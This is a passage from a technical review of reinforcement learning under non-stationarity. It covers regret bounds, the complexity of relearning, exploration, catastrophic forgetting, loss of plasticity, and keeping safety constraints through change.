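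Goel and colleagues answer differently, pointing out that the agent could not have succeeded in any of their tests by using known symbols alone. The planner has no term for standing one block away from a tree, yet the learner found that behaviour through its low-level actions. Lorang, Horvath and colleagues make a similar case in *Adapting to the “Open World”* for a related system in a driving simulator. The symbols may be too coarse to describe a solution that the agent can still learn from experience.

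This answer is convincing for behaviour. But the agent still recognises failure and success in the planner's terms, and its sensor reports the nearest object of each kind in eight directions, so someone has already distinguished a rubber tree from an ordinary one. Lorang and colleagues state that they do not deal with mapping new entities onto symbols. Letting a language model write new symbols during play might loosen this restriction.

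Xue and colleagues can reply that NAPPING needs no symbols, planning language or model of the environment, but it does depend on the trained network's features. If those features don't distinguish the yellow key from the blue one, no division of the feature space will separate them. NAPPING also depends on the scoring function. In one Angry Birds novelty, the agent had to destroy a new object, a bone, to pass the level. This was the only novelty from which the NAPPING agents did not recover. Xue and colleagues explain that the agent would have had to understand that the bone was another kind of pig. Their scoring function counted destroyed pigs, so a shot that broke the bone probably earned no credit.

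## The cost of relearning after the environment changes

WorldCloner could correct its rule about the lock after one observation, yet it needed almost a million steps to act well again. A better algorithm would probably need fewer, but every algorithm will lose some reward, because an agent has to act on outdated beliefs for a while before it can discover that the environment has changed. How much it must lose depends mainly on how fast the environment changes.

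### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, study an agent that goes through $M$ episodes of $H$ steps each, or $T = MH$ steps in all, while rewards and transition probabilities change. They measure its loss by dynamic regret:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ V^{m,*}(s^m) - V^{m,\pi}(s^m) \Big]$$

Here $s^m$ is the starting state of episode $m$, $V^{m,*}$ is the best expected return under that episode's rules, and $V^{m,\pi}$ is the agent's expected return. The standard of comparison therefore changes whenever the environment does.

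The older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the single policy that does best over the whole run. Suppose the lock accepts the yellow key for 1,000 episodes and the blue key for the next 1,000. The agent can try only one key per episode, and each success earns a reward of 1. An agent that always fetches the yellow key earns 1,000. Its static regret is zero because no fixed choice of key earns more, even though it fails in every episode of the second half. Its dynamic regret is 1,000 because an agent that switched keys when the lock changed would earn 2,000.

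The variation budget $\Delta$ limits how much the environment may change in total. The usual definition adds up the largest change in any reward and the largest change in any action's transition probabilities, from each episode to the next:

$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big[ \max_{s,a} \big| r_h^{m+1}(s,a) - r_h^{m}(s,a) \big| + \max_{s,a} \big\| P_h^{m+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_h^{m}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1 \Big]$$

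If an action's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the change counts as 0.2, because its chance of failure also rises by 0.1. Only the largest change for any action counts at each step, so a new lock uses the same amount of the budget in a small grid as in a huge one. The budget measures how much the rules change, and a small change in the rules can alter the best policy almost everywhere.

Mao and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are environments within the budget where its dynamic regret is at least of the order of

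$$S^{1/3} A^{1/3} \Delta^{1/3} H^{2/3} T^{2/3}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

### Where the exponents come from

The dependence on $\Delta$ and $T$ already appears in a problem with one state, two actions and episodes of a single step. Each action gives a random reward of 0 or 1. One action gives 1 with probability $1/2$, and the other with probability $1/2 + g$, where $g$ is small.

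If a run is divided into blocks of $L$ steps, and a coin toss at the start of each block decides which of two actions is better, the agent can learn nothing about the current block from earlier ones. Let $g$ be the difference in average reward between the two actions. An average over $N$ tries is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the agent needs about $1/g^2$ tries to find the better action. If $g = 1/\sqrt{L}$, that takes the whole block. The agent will choose the worse action for a sizeable share of the block and lose about $g \times L = \sqrt{L}$ in reward.

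There are $T/L$ blocks, so the total loss is about $T/\sqrt{L}$. Shorter blocks would make it larger, but they also use more of the budget. Each coin toss can change the rewards by about $1/\sqrt{L}$, which adds up to $T/L^{3/2}$ over the run. This equals $\Delta$ when

$$L = \left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{and the loss is then} \qquad \frac{T}{\sqrt{L}} = \Delta^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

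With more states and actions, the learner has to search more state-action pairs to find the better choice. This raises the loss in a block to about $\sqrt{SAL}$, and the same calculation gives the factor $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}$.

### Steady change

If the world changes at a steady rate, the budget grows in proportion to time. Writing $v = \Delta/T$ for the amount of change per step, the loss per step is about $v^{1/3}$, however long the agent has been learning. Leaving out constants and the other factors, some values are as follows:

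| Change per step | Block length | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1/8,000 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

If the environment changes eight times more slowly, the loss only halves. To cut the loss to a tenth, change must be 1,000 times slower. In a fixed environment, the average loss would fall towards zero as $1/\sqrt{T}$. It also falls towards zero if the environment changes for a while and then stops, because the total change $\Delta$ stays constant while $T$ grows.

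These losses occur in the hardest environments that the budget allows. The coin tosses make each change independent of the last and just small enough to be hard to notice. Real changes often have a pattern, like the seasons, and an agent that learns the pattern can do better. Some real changes are also large, like the new lock, which is evident the first time the yellow key fails. If the lock then stays as it is, the agent has to relearn only once.

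The bound also assumes that the sets of states and actions stay fixed. It applies when a door starts to need a different key, but not when an unfamiliar axe or a new jump action appears.

### Forgetting on a schedule

An ordinary learning algorithm can do much worse than the bound. Suppose an agent estimates the yellow key's chance of success by averaging all its experience, and the key has worked all 10,000 times the agent has tried it. After the lock changes, the key must fail 10,000 times before the estimate falls to a half. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $T$, so its average performance never approaches that of the optimal policy.

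The usual remedy is to discard old experience, and some algorithms do this by using only a sliding window of recent experience. Mao and colleagues' own algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is a form of Q-learning that divides the run into long stretches. At the start of each stretch, it discards what it has learned and resets every value estimate to the highest return still possible. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it keeps trying an action until evidence lowers that action's estimate. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimates of actions with little data, and a further bonus to allow for change since the last restart. After a restart, the blue key and the yellow key have the same estimate, so the agent will try both.

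Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of RestartQ-UCB is at most on the order of $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}HT^{2/3}$. This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or about 4.6 for episodes of 100 steps. In simulations, RestartQ-UCB obtained about as much reward as a leading alternative algorithm, using 0.18% of the computing time.

The basic algorithm needs to know $\Delta$ in advance to set the schedule. If the designer guesses too low, the agent relies on stale data, and if they guess too high, it throws away data that are still good. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, learns a suitable schedule as it goes, but its guarantee has an extra term of order $H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so not knowing the rate of change can add more to the guaranteed loss than the change itself. Mao and colleagues note that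 a later method by Wei and Luo keeps the better dependence on $T$ without knowing $\Delta$. That method needs a lot of memory because it maintains many copies of a learner and switches among them.

An agent could also restart only when it detects a change. That would work well for the lock but would not help in the hardest environments, where the next change is due by the time the agent has convincing evidence of the last one.

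The theory's answer is to forget everything, even though the agent should give up only one small piece of knowledge. The agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, and the budget permits changes anywhere in the table, so no entry is safe to keep. Real environments usually have more structure, so an agent may not need to forget everything. RAPid-Learn, for example, relearned only one step of its plan. Simply continuing to train an existing network is less effective, as with the PPO agent in NovGrid, and a network that trains for a long time can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things.

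A learned model is not automatically safer. Mao and colleagues describe earlier examples in which an agent estimates its model from data pooled across different periods, and the model wrongly implies that the agent can almost never get from one state to another.

### The computation behind one small change

Regret does not measure computing time. Even an agent that is told exactly what has changed must compute how the change affects the value of everything else.

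Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked how long relearning takes when the change is as small as possible. In their setup, one action in one state changes so that some probability shifts from one next state to another. For example, an action that led to a corridor 70% of the time and a ditch 30% of the time might now lead to the corridor 60% of the time and the ditch 40%. The algorithm must then estimate the best achievable return from the starting state, within some permitted error.

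This is a modest demand, since Papadimitriou and Peng do not require the algorithm to write out a new policy. One change can alter the best action in almost every state, and listing the new actions would take too long. Even so, they proved under an assumption discussed below that an update takes time $(SAH)^{1-o(1)}$ on average in the worst case. This is almost proportional to the size of the whole problem, so the algorithm might as well start again. They point out that algorithms for changing environments often restart, and suggest that this may be preferable to updating.

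The proof turns a problem about sets into a changing MDP. It starts with two lists of $n$ sets, $B_1,\dots,B_n$ and $C_1,\dots,C_n$, whose members all come from a small common pool. Either some $C$ lies entirely inside some $B$, or every $C$ has only a tiny overlap with every $B$, and the task is to tell which. Comparing every pair takes about $n^2$ operations, and the assumption implies that no algorithm is substantially faster. The reduction then works as follows:

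1. In the MDP, the agent chooses one of the sets $B_i$ and lands on a random member of it. Members that belong to the current set $C_j$ lead to a reward, and the others lead to nothing. The best choice is the $B_i$ that overlaps most with $C_j$.
2. If the agent lands on a bad member it may go back and choose again, a limited number of times. Suppose each $B$ has 1,000 members and each $C$ has 100. If $C_j$ lies inside some $B_i$, each try succeeds 10% of the time, and ten tries succeed about 65% of the time. If no $B$ shares more than one member with $C_j$, ten tries succeed at most 1% of the time. Even a rough estimate of the starting value tells these cases apart.
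3. To move on to the next $C$, the environment changes where the members lead. The pool is small, so this takes few updates.
4. After running through every $C$, the algorithm has solved the problem about sets. If that takes about $n^2$ operations, and the number of updates was only slightly more than $n$, each update must have taken nearly $n$ operations on average.

The sets $B_i$ cover most of the MDP across its states, actions and steps, so the bound depends on the size of the whole problem.

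Adjusting to an added action takes much less computation. If a state gains a new action and the existing actions stay the same, an algorithm can update its estimate in time that depends on the horizon $H$ and the permitted error but not on the number of states. New states can also be introduced through a series of added actions. One reason these updates take less time is that a new action can only raise values, and a value that never falls and cannot exceed $H$ can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. In the reduction, by contrast, values rise and fall with every new $C$.

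So when an axe appears and adds to what the agent can do, the new values take little computation, provided the agent knows what the axe does. Updating the values takes much more computation when a lock stops accepting the yellow key.

### The assumption has turned out to be false

Papadimitriou and Peng assume the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a puzzle with $n$ on/off switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. In $k$-SAT, each rule mentions at most $k$ switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ checks. Under SETH, one can't do much better in general, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$.

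In 2023 SETH was widely accepted. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it, with algorithms that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe as running in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for every fixed $k$. For large enough $n$, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the proof has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler refutation had appeared.

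The theorem about changing MDPs depends on SETH being true, so it no longer shows that updates require a lot of computation. But this doesn't mean anyone can now do them quickly. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

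Papadimitriou and Peng's reduction also still holds, since it does not use SETH. A fast way to update values would still solve the problem about sets quickly, and there are other reasons to think that problem is hard. A set $C$ lies inside $B$ exactly when it shares no member with the complement of $B$, so the problem becomes finding two sets, one from each list, with no common member. This is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the conjecture that it takes nearly $n^2$ time remains open, and that the new algorithms are not known to refute it.

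The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture should be enough to prove a weaker theorem about algorithms that must track the starting value very precisely. To cover rough estimates, the reduction also requires the wide gap between full containment and tiny overlap, and the hardness proof that Papadimitriou and Peng cite for that version assumes SETH. If hardness with this gap also follows from the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, the full theorem can assume that conjecture instead of SETH.

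Researchers have begun to propose replacements for SETH. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older and weaker hypothesis. It is strong enough to support many other hardness results but not this one, because it could be true even if the switch puzzle can be solved in time $2^{0.9n}$. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a hypothesis about puzzles whose rules get longer as the number of switches grows, and derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from it.

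Even if the assumption were sound, the result would apply only to the worst case. Papadimitriou and Peng acknowledge that a worst-case result never settles a question in deep learning, and they offer theirs as a warning. The MDP in the proof stores thousands of unrelated sets, so information about one doesn't help evaluate another. Ordinary environments are more regular, so a neural network can lower the value of carrying the yellow key in many similar states with one adjustment, which the proof's environment rules out.

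### Exploration after the first success

An agent can work out the consequences of a change only after it has encountered the change, so it has to keep exploring. Researchers usually judge exploration methods by how well they help an agent learn one fixed task. In *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed these methods for use when the task changes. They hypothesized that an agent adapts much more efficiently if it explores in anticipation of such changes.

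*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) followed this up by comparing eleven standard methods on a variety of changes. Some of the methods use intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself, for instance for reaching unfamiliar states. The closest earlier study had compared only methods based on curiosity. Balloch ran the tests both in environments with a few discrete actions and in continuous control, where the agent sets quantities such as forces. In the test with the harmless lava, only some of the methods led agents to discover that it was harmless.

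A method that learns a task well the first time may not relearn well after the environment changes. Suppose an agent receives an exploration bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state it has visited $N$ times. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.01 after 10,000 visits. In a fixed task this decline is useful, because the agent explores widely early on and then settles down to collect reward. But if the rules change later, the visit counts stay high, so the bonus stays small.

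Other methods reward the agent for outcomes that it failed to predict. This bonus returns after a change, but only once the agent has tried the thing that changed. If lava became harmless, an agent that stepped on it would earn the bonus for its unexpected survival and would probably step there again, but the bonus gives it no reason to take the first step. A cruder method that adds constant randomness to the agent's actions may learn the original task more slowly and never perform it quite as well, but the agent will still be trying things when the environment changes.

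A faded exploration bonus matters less when the old route stops yielding reward, as with the new lock. The route's estimated value eventually falls below that of other actions, so an agent that is still learning starts to explore again anyway.

### Why an agent may never find a new shortcut

DreamerV2 kept avoiding the harmless lava because it never tested its prediction that the lava was deadly. A model-free agent has the same problem if it always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. More training doesn't help, because the agent takes the safe route in every further episode, so its estimate for the lava doesn't change.

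A little random exploration does not help much. Suppose the agent picks one of four actions at random 1% of the time and passes the lava once per episode. It will step onto the lava about once in 400 episodes. This step teaches it little because it has no useful estimates for the squares beyond, which it has never visited. It has to cross the whole strip by chance before it learns that there is a route across, and then the higher value has to spread back to the edge.

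Deliberate checks are more efficient, but the agent loses reward each time it checks and the lava is still deadly. Suppose a fatal step loses 0.8 of reward, the shortcut would gain 0.1 per episode, and the lava becomes harmless about once in 40,000 episodes. If the agent checks every $n$ episodes, it loses an average of $0.8/n$ per episode to the checks. After the lava becomes harmless, the agent misses the shortcut for $n/2$ episodes on average, which adds a loss of $0.1 \times (n/2)/40{,}000$ per episode. The total loss is lowest at $n = 800$, where each part is 0.001.

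So the agent can check one well-understood belief with little loss of reward. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often lava becomes harmless, and nobody can estimate the frequency of a change that nobody has conceived of. The agent also holds many other beliefs that could become false without affecting its reward. If it checked 1,000 of them as often as it checks the lava, it would make more than one check in every episode, and if those checks were as dangerous as checking the lava, it would hardly ever reach the goal.

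## Neural networks that must keep learning

An agent that explores enough to discover that a lock has changed still has to learn from the discovery. If its policy is a neural network, training on the new lock can damage unrelated skills, and after enough training the network may barely be able to learn.

Continual reinforcement learning studies problems in which "the best agents never stop learning", a definition that Abel and colleagues published in 2023 and that *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. Whether a problem is continual does not depend on the algorithm applied to it. If an agent could freeze its policy at some point and still do as well as any agent that goes on learning, the problem is not continual. The grid with a permanent yellow lock is therefore not continual. A grid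 whose lock keeps changing colour is continual unless "if one key fails, try the other" counts as a fixed policy, so the answer depends partly on what counts as learning.

For their experiments, Coursey and colleagues use a sequence of tasks that share states and actions but differ in transitions and rewards. Let $V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in task $\kappa$, and $\pi_\kappa$ the best policy the agent found when it trained on that task. The current policy $\pi$ has kept its old skills, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every earlier task and every state

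$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \ge V_{\pi_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \varepsilon.$$

### Overwritten weights and worn-out networks

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn new things. An agent can have either problem without the other. For example, it may learn to open the blue lock quickly but no longer be able to open an old yellow one, or it may still open the yellow lock perfectly but never master the blue one.

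Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and training from zero gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). Task B requires an output of −1 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this output, so training changes only the first weight, to −1. The network now outputs −0.5 for task A's input. The weights (−1, 2) would solve both tasks, but training on task B alone leaves the second weight at 0.5.

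Coursey and colleagues sort the remedies into replay, expansion and regularization. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, which in this example leads to (−1, 2). Expansion adds parts to the network. Regularization penalises changes to weights that mattered before. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which records each weight's value $w^*_i$ after task A together with an importance $F_i$, the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions to that weight. In task B it then minimises the ordinary training objective $L_B$ plus a penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's strength:

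$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[F_1\,(w_1 - w^*_1)^2 + F_2\,(w_2 - w^*_2)^2 + \dots\Big]$$

In the example, both weights matter equally in task A, so EWC penalizes changes to both. The first weight stops somewhere between 0.5 and −1 and the second stays at 0.5, so the network is partly wrong on both tasks. A larger network has more spare weights, so the conflict is usually milder.

Loss of plasticity has less to do with any particular old task. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that it accompanies inactive units, growing weights and increasingly similar features. A common type of unit outputs its weighted input when positive, and zero otherwise. If training pushes the weighted input below zero for every observation, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the error, so training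 doesn't change them.

Large weights probably slow learning because each step changes them proportionately less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth and a weight of 10 by a thousandth. Dohare and colleagues measure the diversity of features by counting the independent patterns that account for 99% of a layer's activity. If a layer's 512 units carry only 20 such patterns, the next layer can combine only those 20, which may not include what a new task needs. The experiments show that these symptoms accompany the loss of plasticity, but not how much each contributes to it.

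### Networks that learn worse with practice

Dohare and colleagues built their first test from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds gave about half a million pairs. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

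In a second test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept practising the old kinds too, so forgetting them could not explain a decline in accuracy. At first its earlier training made it more accurate than a new network trained on the same pictures. After 40 kinds its accuracy began to worsen, and by the end it was 5% below that of the new network.

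The third test used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which earned reward for moving forward efficiently while the friction under its feet changed every 2 million steps. With PPO, the ant learned to walk well at the first friction level but then did worse and worse. More surprisingly, when the friction never changed, the ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it trains on, so it can lose plasticity even in a stationary environment.

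The severity of this failure depends on the set-up. Dohare and colleagues reduced it by tuning the optimiser, which sets the size of each weight change, but performance still declined. In Coursey and colleagues' version, the ant lost and regained pairs of legs over 8 million steps. Most of the agents, nearly all of them based on PPO, improved as the sequence went on. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. In a test with scrambled images of digits, the loss was worst in small networks, though networks with 10,000 units per layer still showed some.

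### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. Ordinary training starts with small random weights and then only adjusts them. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some of that initial randomness. After each ordinary update it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit. If unit $i$ has output $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$, the new score is
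$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$
A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units give its output little weight.
2. It multiplies the number of units above a minimum age by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running count. With 512 units and a rate of 0.00001, the count grows by about 0.005 per update, so it reaches 1 after about 200 updates.
3. When the count passes 1, it picks the eligible unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
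4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new feature cannot disturb what the network already does. Training can then raise these weights if the feature turns out to be useful.
5. It resets the unit's score and age to zero. The minimum age protects the unit from being replaced again before it has had time to prove useful.

In the test with 100 kinds of object, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity, and almost no units died. On the unchanging floor, PPO with continual backpropagation kept improving for all 50 million steps. In these ant experiments, the method also included L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Without the penalty, the method's performance depended heavily on its settings.

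Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that sustained learning needs a random component, but their own results are less clear-cut. With L2 regularization alone, which adds no randomness, the ImageNet network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. L2 regularization alone worked less well for the ant on the unchanging floor, because it made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

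Continual backpropagation addresses the loss of plasticity, but it may make forgetting worse. It replaces units that score low on current usefulness, even if the agent may need them later. Suppose some units are active only when the agent faces a yellow lock. After 500 updates without one, their scores have fallen below 1% of their former level, and they become prime candidates for replacement.

### FAME: separate networks for learning and remembering

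One way to avoid this conflict is to give the two jobs to different networks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a team led from the University of Alberta, call their version FAME. A fast network learns the current task, and a meta network retains what the agent has learned so far. They measure forgetting between two successive tasks as

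$$CF(\pi_{k-1},\pi_k) = \sum_s \mu_{k-1}(s)\; d\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{k-1}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\mu_{k-1}(s)$ is how often the old policy visited state $s$ in the old task, and $d$ is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. It matters that the old policy supplies the weights. An agent that has switched to blue keys no longer visits the states in which it carried a yellow one, so a measure based on its current visits would miss what it has forgotten there.

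When a new task begins, the agent briefly tries the previous fast network, the meta network and a network with random weights, and starts from whichever earns the most reward. The fast network then trains on the task. Towards the end of this training, the agent stores a small sample of the situations it meets and the actions it takes, about 1% or 2% of the training data in the experiments. After the task, the meta network trains to reproduce the stored actions from all tasks so far. Sun and colleagues show that, for a standard choice of $d$, this imitation is equivalent to minimising total forgetting.

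The FAME experiments used sequences of ten tasks for a robot arm, with a million steps per task. In the table, forgetting is the drop in a task's success rate between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. The last column compares how well each method learned new tasks with how well a network restarted for every task learned them.

| Method | Final success rate, all tasks | Forgetting | Learning of new tasks |
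|---|---|---|---|
| Restart for every task | 9% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Keep training one network | 4% | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| PackNet, which reserves weights for each task | 49% | 0 | −0.19 |
| FAME, better version | 77% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In the second row, a network with experience learned new tasks worse than one without any, which agrees with Dohare and colleagues' findings. PackNet forgets nothing, but it requires the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current one. FAME has by far the best success rate, but it learned new tasks only about as well as a restarted network. On these tasks, it prevented old knowledge from harming new learning but made little use of that knowledge. It gained more when the tasks were different modes of one Atari game. In another test, three simple games recurred in random order, and FAME selected the meta network 95% of the time when the game had appeared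 before.

Sun and colleagues assume that the agent is told when a task changes and that states and actions stay the same. The changed lock would also be a problem because the grid looks the same before and after the change, so the meta network would have to imitate both going for the yellow key and going for the blue key from identical pictures. With equal data from both periods, the best fit is to go for each key half the time.

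### Drift without task boundaries

An environment that drifts has no clear boundary at which an agent could store one task and start the next. Chua and colleagues simulated such drift by changing robots' body mass every ten episodes along a noisy wave, and by making the floor of a four-room maze more or less slippery, so that a varying share of the agent's actions went wrong. Agents that protected their old weights did better than agents that reset the last layer of their network. On the robots, the agents that protected their weights also did better than an agent with continual backpropagation.

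The best agent used successor features, which predict the features of the environment that a policy will encounter. It kept a chain of several copies of the parameters that compute them. Ordinary training changes only the first copy. Each copy then moves slightly towards its neighbours, and copies further along the chain move more slowly. A brief disturbance barely affects the slow copies, which then help pull the first copy back, while a lasting change gradually spreads down the chain.

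Agents with six or nine copies learned better than those with three. Making ordinary networks larger did not produce the same gain, so the extra parameters alone don't explain it. Applying the chain to ordinary action values worked best when the mass changed mildly, but successor features worked better under larger changes.

Chua and colleagues conclude that under gradual change, a lack of stability limits agents more than a lack of plasticity. They did not measure plasticity directly, and each result averages only five runs. Their set-up also favours stability. The mass changed too often for an agent to relearn each time, and it could return to earlier values, so a policy suited to the usual range was probably hard to beat. If a lock changes permanently, the slow copies will keep pulling the agent back towards the yellow key for a while.

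### Keeping safety constraints through change

An agent that relearns makes mistakes, and in a physical machine some mistakes do damage. Coursey and colleagues tested whether agents can keep both their old skills and their safety constraints when the task changes. They used three simulated environments:

- **Damaged cheetah.** A running robot loses its back or front leg and later regains it, with a change every million steps. It must stay below a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second.
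- **Damaged ant.** A four-legged robot loses and regains two legs at a time, also under a speed limit.
- **Robot arm.** An arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then goes through the sequence again. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the agent incurs a cost for tilting it.

Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods, with PPO as the baseline. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are designed for safety and limit the average safety cost during training. PPO with EWC and PPO with replay are designed for continual learning. The researchers developed the other two methods themselves. Safe EWC combines EWC with a reward from which it subtracts five times the safety cost. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to weights that mattered in situations with high safety costs. In the results below, forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a fraction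 of what the agent had gained by training on it.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Safety cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
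| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to maintain safety and old skills together. The clearest evidence comes from the arm, where the agents that succeeded at the tasks also knocked the mug around and forgot much of what they had learned. CPPO-PID and Safe EWC forgot little there, but they had learned little in the first place. On the cheetah, Safe EWC did reasonably well on every measure. Its lower reward is partly unavoidable, because the robot is rewarded for speed and the constraint limits speed.

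The types of method did not always differ clearly in their results. On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO did not reduce forgetting, and CPPO-PID, which has no mechanism for remembering, forgot no more than PPO with EWC. Each result also comes from only five runs, and for several methods the arm's safety cost varied by more than its average.

Agents can forget a constraint even when the constraint never changes. When the arm moved from the faucet to the button, CPO's safety cost jumped, although the rule about the mug was the same. It jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it rarely completed the task.

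How the cost enters training also matters. When Coursey and colleagues added it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, they reported results identical to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

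All of this assumes that the agent knows when the task has changed and that the constraint stays appropriate. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses cases in which the constraint becomes outdated. For example, a following distance that is safe in light traffic is too short in heavy traffic. The proposed system, LILAC+, forecasts conditions and tightens its limits in advance. It also compares how fast it expects conditions to change with the changes it has recently coped with, and acts more cautiously if conditions are likely to change faster than it can adapt.

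In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ led to fewer violations than fixed constraints, with competitive reward. But it read the current traffic conditions from the simulator and predicted the next conditions by counting past transitions among a fixed set. It can therefore prepare for heavy traffic if that is in the set, but not for a kind of hazard that nobody has listed.

### A world larger than the agent

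Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, offer a reason for continual learning that applies even if the environment's rules never change. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, summarised their "big world hypothesis" for a 2023 talk by Javed as the idea that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy or value function even with unlimited data.

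Suppose a city has 1,000 doors, each with its own key, and an agent can remember the keys to only ten. With a fixed memory, it can open 1% of the doors. If it spends weeks at a time on one street with ten doors, it can do much better by learning that street's keys and replacing them when it moves on. The agent has to keep learning even though the locks never change, because each move takes it to doors its memory doesn't cover. Continued learning helps only if the agent stays in one place long enough to use what it learns there, and the benefit is much smaller for an agent with a large capacity, such as one that can remember 900 keys.

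In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with Javed to pursue this approach. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data (Cole, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). This restriction is demanding, and lecture slides from the University of Alberta list the lack of a replay store among the reasons deep reinforcement learning has failed on small computers.

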